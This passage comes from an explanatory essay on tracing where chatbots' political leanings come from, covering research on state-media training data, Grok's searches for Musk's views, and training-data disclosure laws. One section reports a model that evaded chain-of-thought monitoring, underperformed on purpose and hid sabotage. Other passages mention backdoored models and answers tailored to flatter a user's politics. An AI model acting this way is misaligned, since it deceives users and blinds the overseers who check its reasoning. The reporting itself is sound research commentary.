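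Törnberg and Schimmel use a model's reports more carefully. Before each answer, they asked the model which option the person asking wanted to hear. When the asker's identity was not stated, the models chose the option Democrats favoured 75 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent when the asker was identified as a progressive Democrat and 19 per cent for a conservative Republican. The researchers treat these replies as evidence of how models respond to the prompt, not of the computation behind the response. The replies suggest that some of the left-wing lean in standard tests comes from tailoring answers to an assumed left-leaning questioner. Changing the stated identity and comparing the answers tests that idea without relying on the model's reports about itself.

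### Reasoning that is becoming harder to monitor

Companies also read chains of thought to detect misconduct. Monitorability, the degree to which a reader can do this, doesn't require a complete explanation. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card called the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

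OpenAI found that Astra was better able to control its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. The company stressed that these findings came largely from such instructions and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. It also stressed that it had found no evidence that the model hid reasoning in unrelated text.

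The overview reports no test on political answers. But a model that can leave sabotage out of its reasoning may also be able to leave out that it is flattering a user's politics. Outsiders would struggle to check this because, as Hao and colleagues note, the raw reasoning of closed models is not public.

Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, networks that run activations through the same layers several times and can therefore do more computation before producing each word. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it sets, which could lead to models whose reasoning steps nobody can read.

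### Grok 4's searches for its owner's views

In July 2025, Willison asked Grok 4, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." The visible chain of thought described the question as controversial, then showed a search for Elon Musk's stance and another for his posts on the subject. One line read "Currently looking at his views to see if they guide the answer." Grok answered "Israel", which on its own would not have revealed the searches for Musk's views.

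Other users saw the same thing. According to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025), 54 of the 64 citations in one answer about the conflict concerned Musk's views, and TechCrunch reproduced the behaviour on other topics. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that the reasoning for a question about immigration included "Searching for Elon Musk views on US immigration."

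The searches are better evidence than the sentences around them because they were actions that returned a list of pages and posts. They proved that Grok sometimes retrieved its owner's views before answering a political question, but not that those views decided the answer. Swapping Musk's posts for posts taking the other side would have tested whether they did.

The examples also did not show how common the behaviour was. Willison knew of two similar cases besides his own, and of one in which Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok wrote a long comparison of both sides.

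The reasoning also did not explain why Grok looked for Musk's views. The system prompt that Grok repeated to Willison did not mention them. Willison's best guess was that the model associated itself with xAI, and xAI with Musk, and so treated Musk's opinions as relevant to its own. xAI gave a similar account on 15 July, but this describes only the steps between the question and the search, not what in Grok's training made those steps likely. The company changed the system prompt and, according to The Decoder, wrote that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", which suggests that it thought the prompt was not the whole cause.

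### What a model can report about its training

A user might ask the chatbot what in its training made it defend immigration. The model can draw only on the text it has been given and its parameters, which contain no record of the documents that changed them. It can still write a fluent answer, because its training data probably includes articles about political bias in chatbots. It might say that its training data leans left, which may be true, but it could have learned that claim from a newspaper. If the developer trained it on a description of how it was trained, it may just repeat that description.

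Models can, however, describe some tendencies they learned in training. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to choose risky options in economic decisions. The training examples never described the choices as risky, but the models described themselves as risk-seeking. Other models had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. They could sometimes report that they had one, but by default they could not state the trigger.

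A model's description of itself may be accurate but no better than an outsider's. *Looking Inward* (Binder and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better, which suggests it had some access to information that its past answers did not contain. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones, so it may not extend to a task as complex as explaining a political stance.

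A political version of Betley's experiment would fine-tune one copy of a model on answers defending immigration and another on answers opposing it, then ask each copy to describe its views in a new conversation. If the first copy described itself as more favorable to immigration than the second did, that would show the models can report a stance they acquired in training. They still might not be able to report its source. For example, one model might learn to avoid taking sides by training on GPT-3.5's answers and another by training on human writing, and both could describe themselves as neutral.

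### Using an explanation

The safest rule is to treat an explanation as a source of hypotheses and to test each one by another method.

| Stated reason | Possible test |
|---|---|
| "My guidelines ask me to be balanced" | Remove the instruction and repeat the question |
| "You mentioned that you are conservative" | Remove or reverse the stated affiliation |
| "The studies I found support immigration" | Supply studies that reach the opposite conclusion |
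| "I want to avoid causing offence" | Steer the activations away from a direction for offensiveness |
| "My training data favours this view" | Compare models trained on different data |

A reason that a model mentions needs testing as much as one it might have left out. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) measured how often DeepSeek-R1's answer had changed when the model mentioned a cue. It had changed in 85 per cent of these cases for one cue and 11 per cent for another. An investigator who can't test a stated reason should therefore report it as something the model wrote, not as the cause of its stance.

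## A worked trace from state media to model answers

No single method can trace a stance from its source to a chatbot's answer, so an investigator has to combine several. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for state-controlled news in *State media control influences large language models*. They argue that governments that control their media already influence what chatbots write, because companies train models on web text those governments have shaped. Five of their six studies concern China, and the sixth compares 37 other countries. They acknowledge that no single study is decisive, since each result has other possible explanations, but they think influence through training data fits all six results best.

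They call their source material state-coordinated media. It consists of 530,694 newspaper articles that an earlier study traced to central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

### State-scripted text in a public corpus

The first study looked for this material in CulturaX, a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl, which has about 189 million documents in Chinese. The team listed every run of five consecutive words in each document and calculated how far the lists overlapped. If no run occurs twice in a document, the measure, called cosine similarity, is

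s = m / √(n₁ n₂)

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs in the two documents, and m is the number they share. The team counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. A news article with 100 runs and a web page with 400 reach that score if they share 40, so a matching page may contain less than half of the article, along with advertisements and other news. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One attributed the overlap to copying in 86 per cent of those pairs, and the other in 95 per cent.

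About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. Among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, 3 to 24 per cent matched, depending on the keyword. The share for pages about football or the weather was close to the overall rate.

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same researchers for general readers, describes state-produced news as 41 times more common in a typical training set than Chinese-language Wikipedia. The researchers identified state media by its wording but Wikipedia by its web address, so they didn't count pages that copied Wikipedia articles towards Wikipedia's total. When they matched Wikipedia's text in the same way as the state media, which is a fairer comparison, the ratio was still about 12.

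Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer that blocked all such sites would still keep most of them. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer.

A match in exact wording doesn't show whether the page endorses the official text or quotes it to criticise it. CulturaX also isn't known to be the training corpus for ChatGPT or Claude, so the next study examined the commercial models directly.

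### Phrases that commercial models can complete

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret, so the team tested what their models had memorized. It selected the 1,000 20-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web pages, then gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. It counted a phrase as memorized if changing fewer than 40 per cent of the characters would turn the model's continuation into the real one.

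The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases. A stricter limit of 20 per cent roughly halved that share. The team chose phrases that recur often, so these figures do not estimate how much state media the models have memorized overall.

The state-media phrases were harder to guess than phrases from ordinary web pages, which counts against the explanation that official slogans are simply predictable. Waight and colleagues counted how many ways each opening continued in a sample of CulturaX. Only 6 per cent of the state-media openings had a single continuation, compared with 44 per cent of the web-page openings.

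The models completed the state phrases at least as often as the ordinary ones, but this may only reflect how developers cleaned the training data. The printed examples of ordinary phrases are mostly copyright notices and disclaimers, which a developer may well remove before training.

A model could also have picked up a slogan from a critical article or an academic paper. The team also tested randomly chosen three-sentence passages from widely printed scripted articles and again found memorized text, which is harder to explain this way. So the commercial models very probably trained on some state-coordinated media. This result doesn't show whether the text changed any political answers, though, because a model that can recite a speech may still describe its author as a dictator.

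### Training a model on more of it

To test for an effect, the researchers needed a model whose training they could change. They chose Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, because its original training data contained very little Chinese and so almost no Chinese state media. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news
- news from the same state-controlled press that did not follow a script, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length
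- other web pages from CulturaX, matched by length and chosen to share almost no text with state-coordinated media

They saved a checkpoint after every 6,400 examples, up to 64,000, and fine-tuned each one on the same 6,706 mostly English instructions. Each checkpoint then answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared every answer with the one from a Llama 2 model fine-tuned only on the instructions, and chose whichever was more favourable to China.

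After further training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the answer more favourable to the government in nearly 80 per cent of these comparisons. If the training had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50 per cent. It does not measure how much more favourable the answers were or how many of them praised the government.

The other two sets of documents also raised favourability, though less. The scripts' own contribution is therefore the difference between the groups, which is smaller than the gap between 50 and 80 per cent. The paper includes the models' answers to a few of the questions, and the scripts' effect varied between them. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on ordinary Chinese web pages both said yes, while the model trained on scripted news called China a democratic country. When asked whether local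 elections in China are fair, the original model answered "to a certain extent", while all three further-trained models, including the one trained on ordinary web pages, began by calling them fair and just.

Those ordinary pages come from a web that the government also censors. Censorship may explain part of their effect, because it removes criticism without leaving any scripted text to match. But the pages may also be more favourable to China because many of their writers are. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

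The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is the paper's best evidence that the scripts themselves matter. But the topic categories were as broad as "business and finance", so scripted articles may concentrate on the more flattering subjects within each. The result held when the team used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and when it rated each answer separately instead of comparing pairs.

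The larger doubt is whether the experiment resembles commercial training. Each example contained at most 512 tokens, so 6,400 of them total at most 3.3 million tokens, which is tiny by pretraining standards. Llama 2 received them at the end, however, when new text tends to have the most influence. In ordinary pretraining, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of tokens of other text, much of it in Chinese and some of it critical of the government. The team also trained only a LoRA add-on, not all the parameters. The instructions that followed were few and general, whereas a company would do much more post-training. Waight and colleagues accept that they do not know how closely the experiment imitates commercial training. It shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, but not how large the effect would be in a commercial model.

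In the experiment, the scripted news affected answers in Chinese most, then answers in languages that share written characters with it, such as Japanese. Answers in English changed less. If commercial models had learned from the same material, their answers should therefore also be more favourable to China's government when the questions are in Chinese.

### The same questions in Chinese and English

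The fourth study, which was preregistered, tested this prediction on GPT-3.5. The model answered each question in both languages. The researchers translated the answers so that both were in the same language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable one without knowing which language each prompt had been in. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 per cent of the time for 70 questions about China, and 52.8 per cent of the time for 191 questions about other countries.

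The answers about other countries varied more in how favourable they were than the second figure shows. Raters strongly preferred the Chinese-prompted answer to some questions and the English-prompted answer to others. A larger test with AI judges partly explains this. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese, while answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. One would expect this from a model trained on China's official press, which treats the Russian and North Korean governments gently, but other explanations would also fit.

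On questions about China, the AI judges chose the Chinese-prompted answer between 69 and 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The difference was bigger in each company's larger model.

In the fifth study, the team replaced its own questions with 952 written by real people, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Most came from WildChat and the rest from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese, so the effect did not depend on the researchers' blunt wording, such as "Is Xi Jinping a dictator?". The study does not show how many people receive such answers. The team estimated that 1.7 per cent of WildChat's Chinese-language conversations began with a question or request about Chinese politics, and that about half of those asked the model to write something, such as a school essay.

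Neither study can show that the difference comes from training text. A model may infer who is asking from the language of the question. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models shift their political answers towards what the questioner seems to want, and somebody who writes in simplified Chinese probably lives in China. An investigator could test this by stating the user's identity in both languages. If the model is only tailoring its answers to the user, an English question from "a civil servant in Beijing" should get a more favourable answer than a Chinese question from "a student in Chicago". If the language itself matters, the Chinese question should get the more favourable answer.

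### Thirty-seven other countries

If state control of the media has this effect in general, the effect should also appear outside China. The sixth study used countries that are home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of their national language, so that one government has a large influence on the text in that language. Vietnam qualifies, for example, but no Spanish-speaking country does. Four GPT and Claude models answered about 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English. The lower a country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, the more often the answer in the national language was more favourable than the answer in English.

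The researchers also asked about the United States and China in each of these languages. The pattern largely disappeared, so the languages of less free countries do not simply produce more favourable answers about everything. However, models using those languages were also somewhat more favourable to China.

The evidence is a correlation across a small number of countries, only ten of which fall into the two least free categories. Those countries also differ from Sweden or Denmark in other ways. For example, models may write Turkmen less well than Swedish, and weaker command of a language may produce blander answers. A high score could also partly reflect warmth towards a country instead of its rulers, because the AI judges chose the answer more favourable to the country and some questions were about opposition leaders.

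The team did not repeat its search of the training data for state media from these countries. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million state media articles, could make that possible. If state text were common in the Vietnamese part of CulturaX and rare in the Swedish part, the explanation would depend much less on the press freedom scores.

All the commercial models in the paper have since been retired. Good Authority reports that the findings held when the team repeated the analyses on newer models, and that GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern across 38 countries. The effect is therefore not limited to the retired models, but repeating the same comparison does not rule out the alternative explanations.

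### Pretraining, post-training or both

Bladon and Bent found that Qwen's preference for China appeared only after post-training, and concluded that national favour comes from "the humans, not the data". Despite the apparent conflict, their finding could be compatible with the account in these studies, because Bladon and Bent compared base models with finished assistants, while Waight and colleagues compared one finished assistant's answers in two languages. A model could acquire a general preference for a country in post-training and still be more favourable to it in the language of that country's press.

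Bladon and Bent's own results show such a language effect. Apart from Qwen, whose score was already near its ceiling, the assistants were more favourable to China when asked in Chinese than in the other languages, and all four Chinese-made models became less favourable when asked in French. Bladon and Bent attribute the preference to post-training and say the prompt's language strengthens or weakens it. The results would also fit a model that draws on French web pages when it writes in French.

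Other studies find that both the prompt's language and the model's developer affect the answers. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) compared American and Chinese models on 60 political issues, using 36,000 prompts. The language of the prompt had the larger effect on issues related to China, while the model's country of origin better predicted its slant on American governance and foreign policy. In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025), answers almost always followed the language of the question more closely than the model's main training language. Waight and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1's answers were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99 per cent of prompts, whether the prompts were in English or Chinese.

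None of these comparisons shows which training stage caused the difference, because two companies' models differ in both pretraining data and post-training, and so does one model's training in two languages. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) comes closer, finding that the probability a base model assigned to different parties' texts predicted how well the instruction-tuned version translated them. The paper concludes that unequal treatment of parties comes from pretraining and that instruction tuning hardly changes it. Translating a party's speech badly is different from favouring a government, but the result shows that an imbalance can persist from pretraining through instruction tuning.

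I think both accounts are probably right about different models. Qwen's preference in English comes mostly from post-training. Training text is the better explanation for GPT and Claude, because an American company has no obvious reason to teach its model to flatter the Chinese Communist Party, and because Bladon and Bent found that post-training moved Western models against China.

That last finding also suggests a serious rival explanation. The audits measure only the difference between answers in two languages, and that difference could come from something raising the Chinese answers or lowering the English ones. Suppose a base model's answers about China average 5 out of 10 for favourability in both languages. If post-training, done mostly in English, lowers the English answers to 3 but the Chinese ones only to 4, judges will usually find the Chinese answer more favourable, even if state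 media had no influence. Training a model mainly in English to criticise repressive governments would also produce the largest gaps for the countries with the least press freedom.

Waight and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. They repeated part of the 37-country study with Spanish and then Chinese in place of English, and the pattern held in every case except Claude Sonnet with Chinese. If criticism learned in English were the whole cause, replacing English should have weakened the pattern more. But what models learn in English might carry over to Spanish much better than to Turkmen, so the results weaken the rival explanation without ruling it out.

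The easiest way to tell the two explanations apart is to ask open-weight base models, and the assistants trained from them, the 144 questions about China in both languages. If state media in the pretraining data caused the gap, the base models should already show it. If English post-training caused it, the gap should appear only after that training, mainly because the English answers change. Base models answer inconsistently, so the researchers would need to compare the probabilities the models assign to fixed favourable and unfavourable replies.

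A more conclusive test would train small models from scratch on two corpora, one with the matching 1.64 per cent of Chinese documents and one with other Chinese pages instead. Each model would then go through the same post-training, once in English and once in Chinese. The researchers' experiment with Llama 2 suggests that the language of post-training matters, because translating the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese weakened the effect of the scripted news. Post-training can apparently mask some of what a model learned from state media, even when the instructions are unrelated to politics.

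If models trained on the two corpora gave the same answers, this would rule out the scripted articles as the cause, but not state control of the media as a whole, because replacing the articles would not restore the criticism that censors had removed. A third corpus, with added Chinese-language journalism from outside the mainland, would help test the effect of that censorship.

### A pattern for other traces

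The same steps work for other claims about where a model's stance came from. The table applies them to an invented claim that a think tank's reports taught a chatbot to defend immigration.

| Step | Test | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Search the corpus for passages from the reports, and for another think tank's in the same way | Hardly any matches |
| Uptake | Turn web search off and ask the model to complete distinctive sentences | It does no better than on sentences published after its training ended |
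| Effect under intervention | Train one copy on the reports and another on different writing about immigration | Both copies change equally |
| Matching pattern in deployed systems | Predict where the lean should be strongest, such as on topics the think tank covers most | The lean is just as strong on topics it ignores |
| Rival causes excluded | Vary the user's stated politics, and compare the base model with the assistant | The lean follows the user, or appears only after post-training on unrelated data |

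The first two steps can fail even if the claim is true. A model may have learned an argument from the reports without memorizing any of their sentences, or learned it from newspapers that paraphrased them. The fourth step can also fail when the claim is true. Waight and colleagues point out that a company could remove the difference between languages without removing the influence of state media, for example by translating every question before the model answers it.

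The third step deserves the most effort because it is the only one that changes the suspected cause. It also needs the most careful comparison group. If the team had trained Llama 2 only on scripted news, they would have credited the scripts with changes that ordinary Chinese web pages can also produce.

All five steps should, if possible, use the same model. In the study of state media, the matching documents were in CulturaX, the training experiment used Llama, and the audits tested GPT and Claude. Connecting these results requires assuming that the systems are alike in the relevant way. A developer with its own corpus, checkpoints and finished assistant could run all five steps without that assumption.

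## What developers disclose and what governments require

An investigator outside the company that built a model can run only the steps of a trace that the company's disclosures allow. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats an investigator's access as the first thing that shapes an investigation of an AI system. It divides access into three levels, but tracing a political stance requires a finer division.

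| Access | Steps that become possible | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Reword the question, state a different political identity, switch memory or search on and off | The system prompt, the temperature, and any guarantee that next week's model is the same |
| Programming interface | Collect thousands of answers, add a system prompt, swap the retrieved pages | Hidden instructions, activations, training data |
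| Open weights | Keep a fixed copy, probe and steer activations, fine-tune copies on opposing examples | Training data, and usually the checkpoints between base model and assistant |
| Fully open model | Search and label the training text, compare checkpoints, estimate influence, retrain without a group of documents | The data behind other companies' models that wrote some of the text |
| Inside the company | All of these on the commercial model, plus logs of single replies and the instructions given to raters | Causes that nobody recorded |

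The rows can't be strictly ranked by level of access. A newspaper that builds a chatbot on a rented model has what *AI Forensics* calls grey-box access: the logs, the system prompt and the retrieved pages, but not the parameters. The newspaper can find out that a retrieved article slanted a reply about immigration, while a researcher who has an open-weight model but no record of the conversation cannot.

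Even full access to a model may be incomplete. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that "white-box" access typically gives an auditor the weights, the training procedure and the source code, but not the training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses a separate term, "outside-the-box" access, for access to training data, documentation and internal evaluations. Even a public pretraining corpus leaves gaps. Of the three models in the first version of the study by Ceron and colleagues, only OLMo 2 came with post-training data that they could examine.

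*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should at least be able to query the system, because its answers are evidence about that particular system and are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice. The guarantee holds only for the means of access that the auditor tested. In October 2026, for example, the ChatGPT app declined to name a candidate when the API did so readily.

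### What developers publish

Few releases reach the fourth row, but Olmo 3 and Apertus do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes how a Swiss public consortium trained Apertus, a national model, on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Mozilla also examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Even fully open models are imperfect stand-ins for commercial ones. Apertus's developers left out websites that had opted out of AI crawling, so its corpus probably contains less journalism than the corpus of a company that pays newspapers for licences.

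*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best overview of commercial practice. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. The indicators that matter most for tracing a stance cover how the company acquired its data (12 indicators), what the data contain (5), and how the company wants the model to behave (4).

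| Developer and model | Data acquisition | Data properties | Behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% | 75% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% | 75% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 17% | 20% | 75% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% | 75% |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The large chatbot companies are much more willing to publish what they want a model to do than what they trained it on. Companies that publish their models' weights, such as DeepSeek and Meta, are not much more open about training data. Their 20 per cent scores on data properties came from stating how much data they used, which doesn't help explain why a model defends immigration.

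The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this overstates the change in companies' behaviour because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the two editions, and Wan and colleagues made several others stricter. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) urges care in reading the fall for this reason. However, companies did cooperate less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 per cent of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent.

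Some of the less prominent indicators bear directly on tracing. Seven companies named the models that theirs derived from, so an investigator knows which other models to test with questions about immigration. Six, including Meta and xAI, published no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, so an outsider who repeats a test may not know whether the model has changed. None of the five data indicators covers political content, so IBM did not have to count how many of its documents defend immigration to score 95 overall, the highest score in the index's history.

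Developers may disclose their system prompts only in part. Marc Faddoul, who directs the research group AI Forensics, wrote in the Taipei Times in 2026 that the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini remain secret. Yet Anthropic received full marks for behaviour policy, where one of the four indicators is disclosure of the default system prompt. That indicator requires a prompt for only one distribution channel, so a company can earn the point and keep its other prompts private. xAI's published prompts lacked the three lines that the company later blamed for Grok's posts about Hitler.

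### What a behaviour specification can show

Developers also publish documents that describe how a model should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in May 2024, tells the model to take an objective point of view by default and not to steer users towards its own agenda. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be fair to people across the political spectrum and, by default, not to volunteer political opinions.

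These documents state intentions. Before a sentence in one of them affects a reply about immigration, somebody has to turn it into training examples or a grading guide, raters or other models have to apply the guide, and training has to produce the intended behavior on questions the examples did not cover. A reward model that already scores left-leaning statements higher could undo the intention at the second step. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic acknowledges that training may not work as it intends.

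A model's behavior can match its specification without being caused by it. Llama 3, for example, became more neutral on immigration after fine-tuning on WildChat, with no specification involved. To show that a specification caused the behavior, a developer would have to train one copy of the model with examples derived from the specification and another without them, then compare their answers. Anthropic uses its constitution to produce training data, so this experiment could well find an effect for Claude.

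A specification is still useful to an investigator, because it is dated and can be checked against the model's answers. If OpenAI rewrites its guidance on political topics and the next model answers differently on those topics but not on others, the new guidance is a plausible cause. If the specification requires balance but the model defends immigration in 74 per cent of its answers, the company probably didn't intend the slant, and the investigator can examine the training data next.

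### The European summary

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. In July 2025 the European Commission issued a template for the summary, which covers both pretraining and post-training data. Providers name the large public datasets they used, describe their licensed data and user data in general terms, and identify models on the market that generated synthetic data for them. They also list the top 10 per cent of web domains by the amount of text scraped, though small companies list fewer.

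The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, while models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through its programming interface or by other technical means, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The summary helps investigators identify which websites and other models could have supplied a stance. They could match the listed domains against news outlets with known leanings. But the template doesn't require developers to disclose how much text came from each domain, so a list of ten left-leaning newspapers and ten right-leaning ones would look balanced even if the left-leaning papers had supplied nine-tenths of the words.

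The list could also lead readers who judge a corpus by its recognisable names to miss much of the right-leaning text. In the first version of their study, Ceron and colleagues found that the political text in OLMo 2's web data came mostly from blogs, with BlogSpot and WordPress the largest sources. Left-leaning documents came more often from established outlets such as the Guardian, while right-leaning ones came more often from blogs. A list of domains shows the Guardian separately but may group thousands of blogs under one platform's name.

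### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires less. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering twelve topics, according to the court order quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* lists some of them, including the datasets' sources and owners, their approximate size, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected them, and how it modified them. The law has no enforcement provision, so the state's attorney general must enforce it through general unfair competition law.

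*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. The summary may give her a dataset source and a collection period, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. Somebody tracing a political argument has the same problem, though the dates can rule out some sources. If a think tank published its report after collection ended, the model didn't learn from it in training.

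xAI sued to stop the law. A federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend it while the case continues, on the ground that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. He did not rule that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the appeal judges appeared sceptical of the company at a hearing on 18 November. Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November.

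### The American order on "woke AI"

The EU and California regulate disclosure but not a model's politics. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, does address politics, but only in language models that federal agencies buy. Its two principles require these models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, which the order explains as not manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

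The word "intentionally" makes the order's rule partly about causes. An ideological lean that a model picked up from web pages doesn't obviously break the rule, but the same lean might break it if it came from a line in the system prompt. The order lets vendors comply by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations, and discourages agencies from demanding the weights. A behaviour specification is relevant evidence of what the vendor intended, but it is poor evidence that the model is neutral.

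The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies must obtain at least a vendor's acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model and its data, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. If they need more, they can ask about training activities, system prompts and tests for bias. These additional details would help establish whether an instruction or a deliberate training choice produced a slanted answer. However, vendors give them to the purchasing agency, which is not required to publish them.

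### China's rules on sources and content

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites the subversion of state power. Providers must use training data from lawful sources. During an inspection, they must explain to the authorities the data's source and size, the labelling rules and how the algorithm works.

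A technical document of February 2024, since developed into a national standard, sets out procedures for this. Developers sample each source before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or harmful, a category that includes political offences. They record where the data came from, and test the finished model on one set of questions it should refuse and another it should answer, with a pass mark for each.

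Those records would answer some questions that outsiders have had to leave open. Alibaba's labelling rules, for example, might show whether anyone intended Qwen's preference for China. Chinese regulators can ask for these records, but researchers and users cannot. The source test suggests another way a government can shape a corpus. A developer that follows the test drops websites critical of the government before training starts, leaving no trace of them in the data.

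### The case against fuller disclosure

xAI told the court that AB 2013 would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, because developers spend heavily on finding good data, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reported. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle but found xAI's claims too general. Mondaq adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty. IBM also met every one of the index's 34 indicators on data, computing and other resources.

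These replies are convincing about summaries but much less so about the corpus itself, which a competitor could copy if it were published. Outsiders would need the corpus to search for pages on immigration. One compromise is what *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* calls "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders run whatever analysis they like on a system but cannot copy its parameters. Under a similar arrangement for data, outsiders could get counts and stance labels while the documents stay with the company.

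Copyright probably explains more of developers' silence about their training data. Wan and colleagues name the continuing lawsuits as a reason for companies to say little about it. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that no American court has settled whether developers may train on protected work without permission. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works, over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. A developer that lists the books it used may therefore help copyright holders bring claims against it.

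Authors can answer that this is why they need the list. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) say that creators protest because non-disclosure prevents them from exercising their rights. They also show that the parties want different things from attribution, which could distort attempts to trace a model's political statements to their sources. A newspaper has a reason to exaggerate its influence on a chatbot if it hopes to be paid for it, and to deny that influence if it is accused of slanting the chatbot.

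Privacy is a stronger objection to releasing whole datasets than to releasing summaries. Web pages contain names and addresses, and fine-tuning sets may contain users' conversations. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) argues for disclosure by citing a widely used image dataset in which outside researchers found child sexual abuse material. They could not have found it if the dataset had been secret. But the case also shows a risk of open datasets, because anyone who downloaded this one got access to the material too.

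Disclosure could also help people who want to plant text in training data. Olmo 3's published recipe shows which pages its quality filter favours, and a propagandist could write pages to match. But secrecy offers limited protection, since text from Chinese state media already reaches training corpora through ordinary websites. Waight and colleagues could measure this only because the corpus they searched was public. Publishing the data promptly and the exact filter settings after a delay would keep most of the benefit of disclosure.

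Some transparency rules burden small developers more than others. Mullin (2025), in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, explains that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed another California transparency bill as a threat to small developers. A developer can summarize its datasets at little cost, but it could need a legal department if it had to identify the individual works in them.

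A last objection is that the summaries don't help anyone. Whitmer and Rashkovich report that xAI argued consumers don't care about training data. They compare a summary to an ingredient label, and the Open Markets Institute, which supports California in the appeal, says that basic disclosures can help identify bias. The comparison is weaker for political content, because shoppers know what sugar does, but nobody can predict from a list of domains how a model will answer a question about immigration. Even Ceron and colleagues, who had the full text, found only a correlation. The summaries are more useful to investigators, who can use them to decide what to test.

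### Whether tracing helps governments dictate
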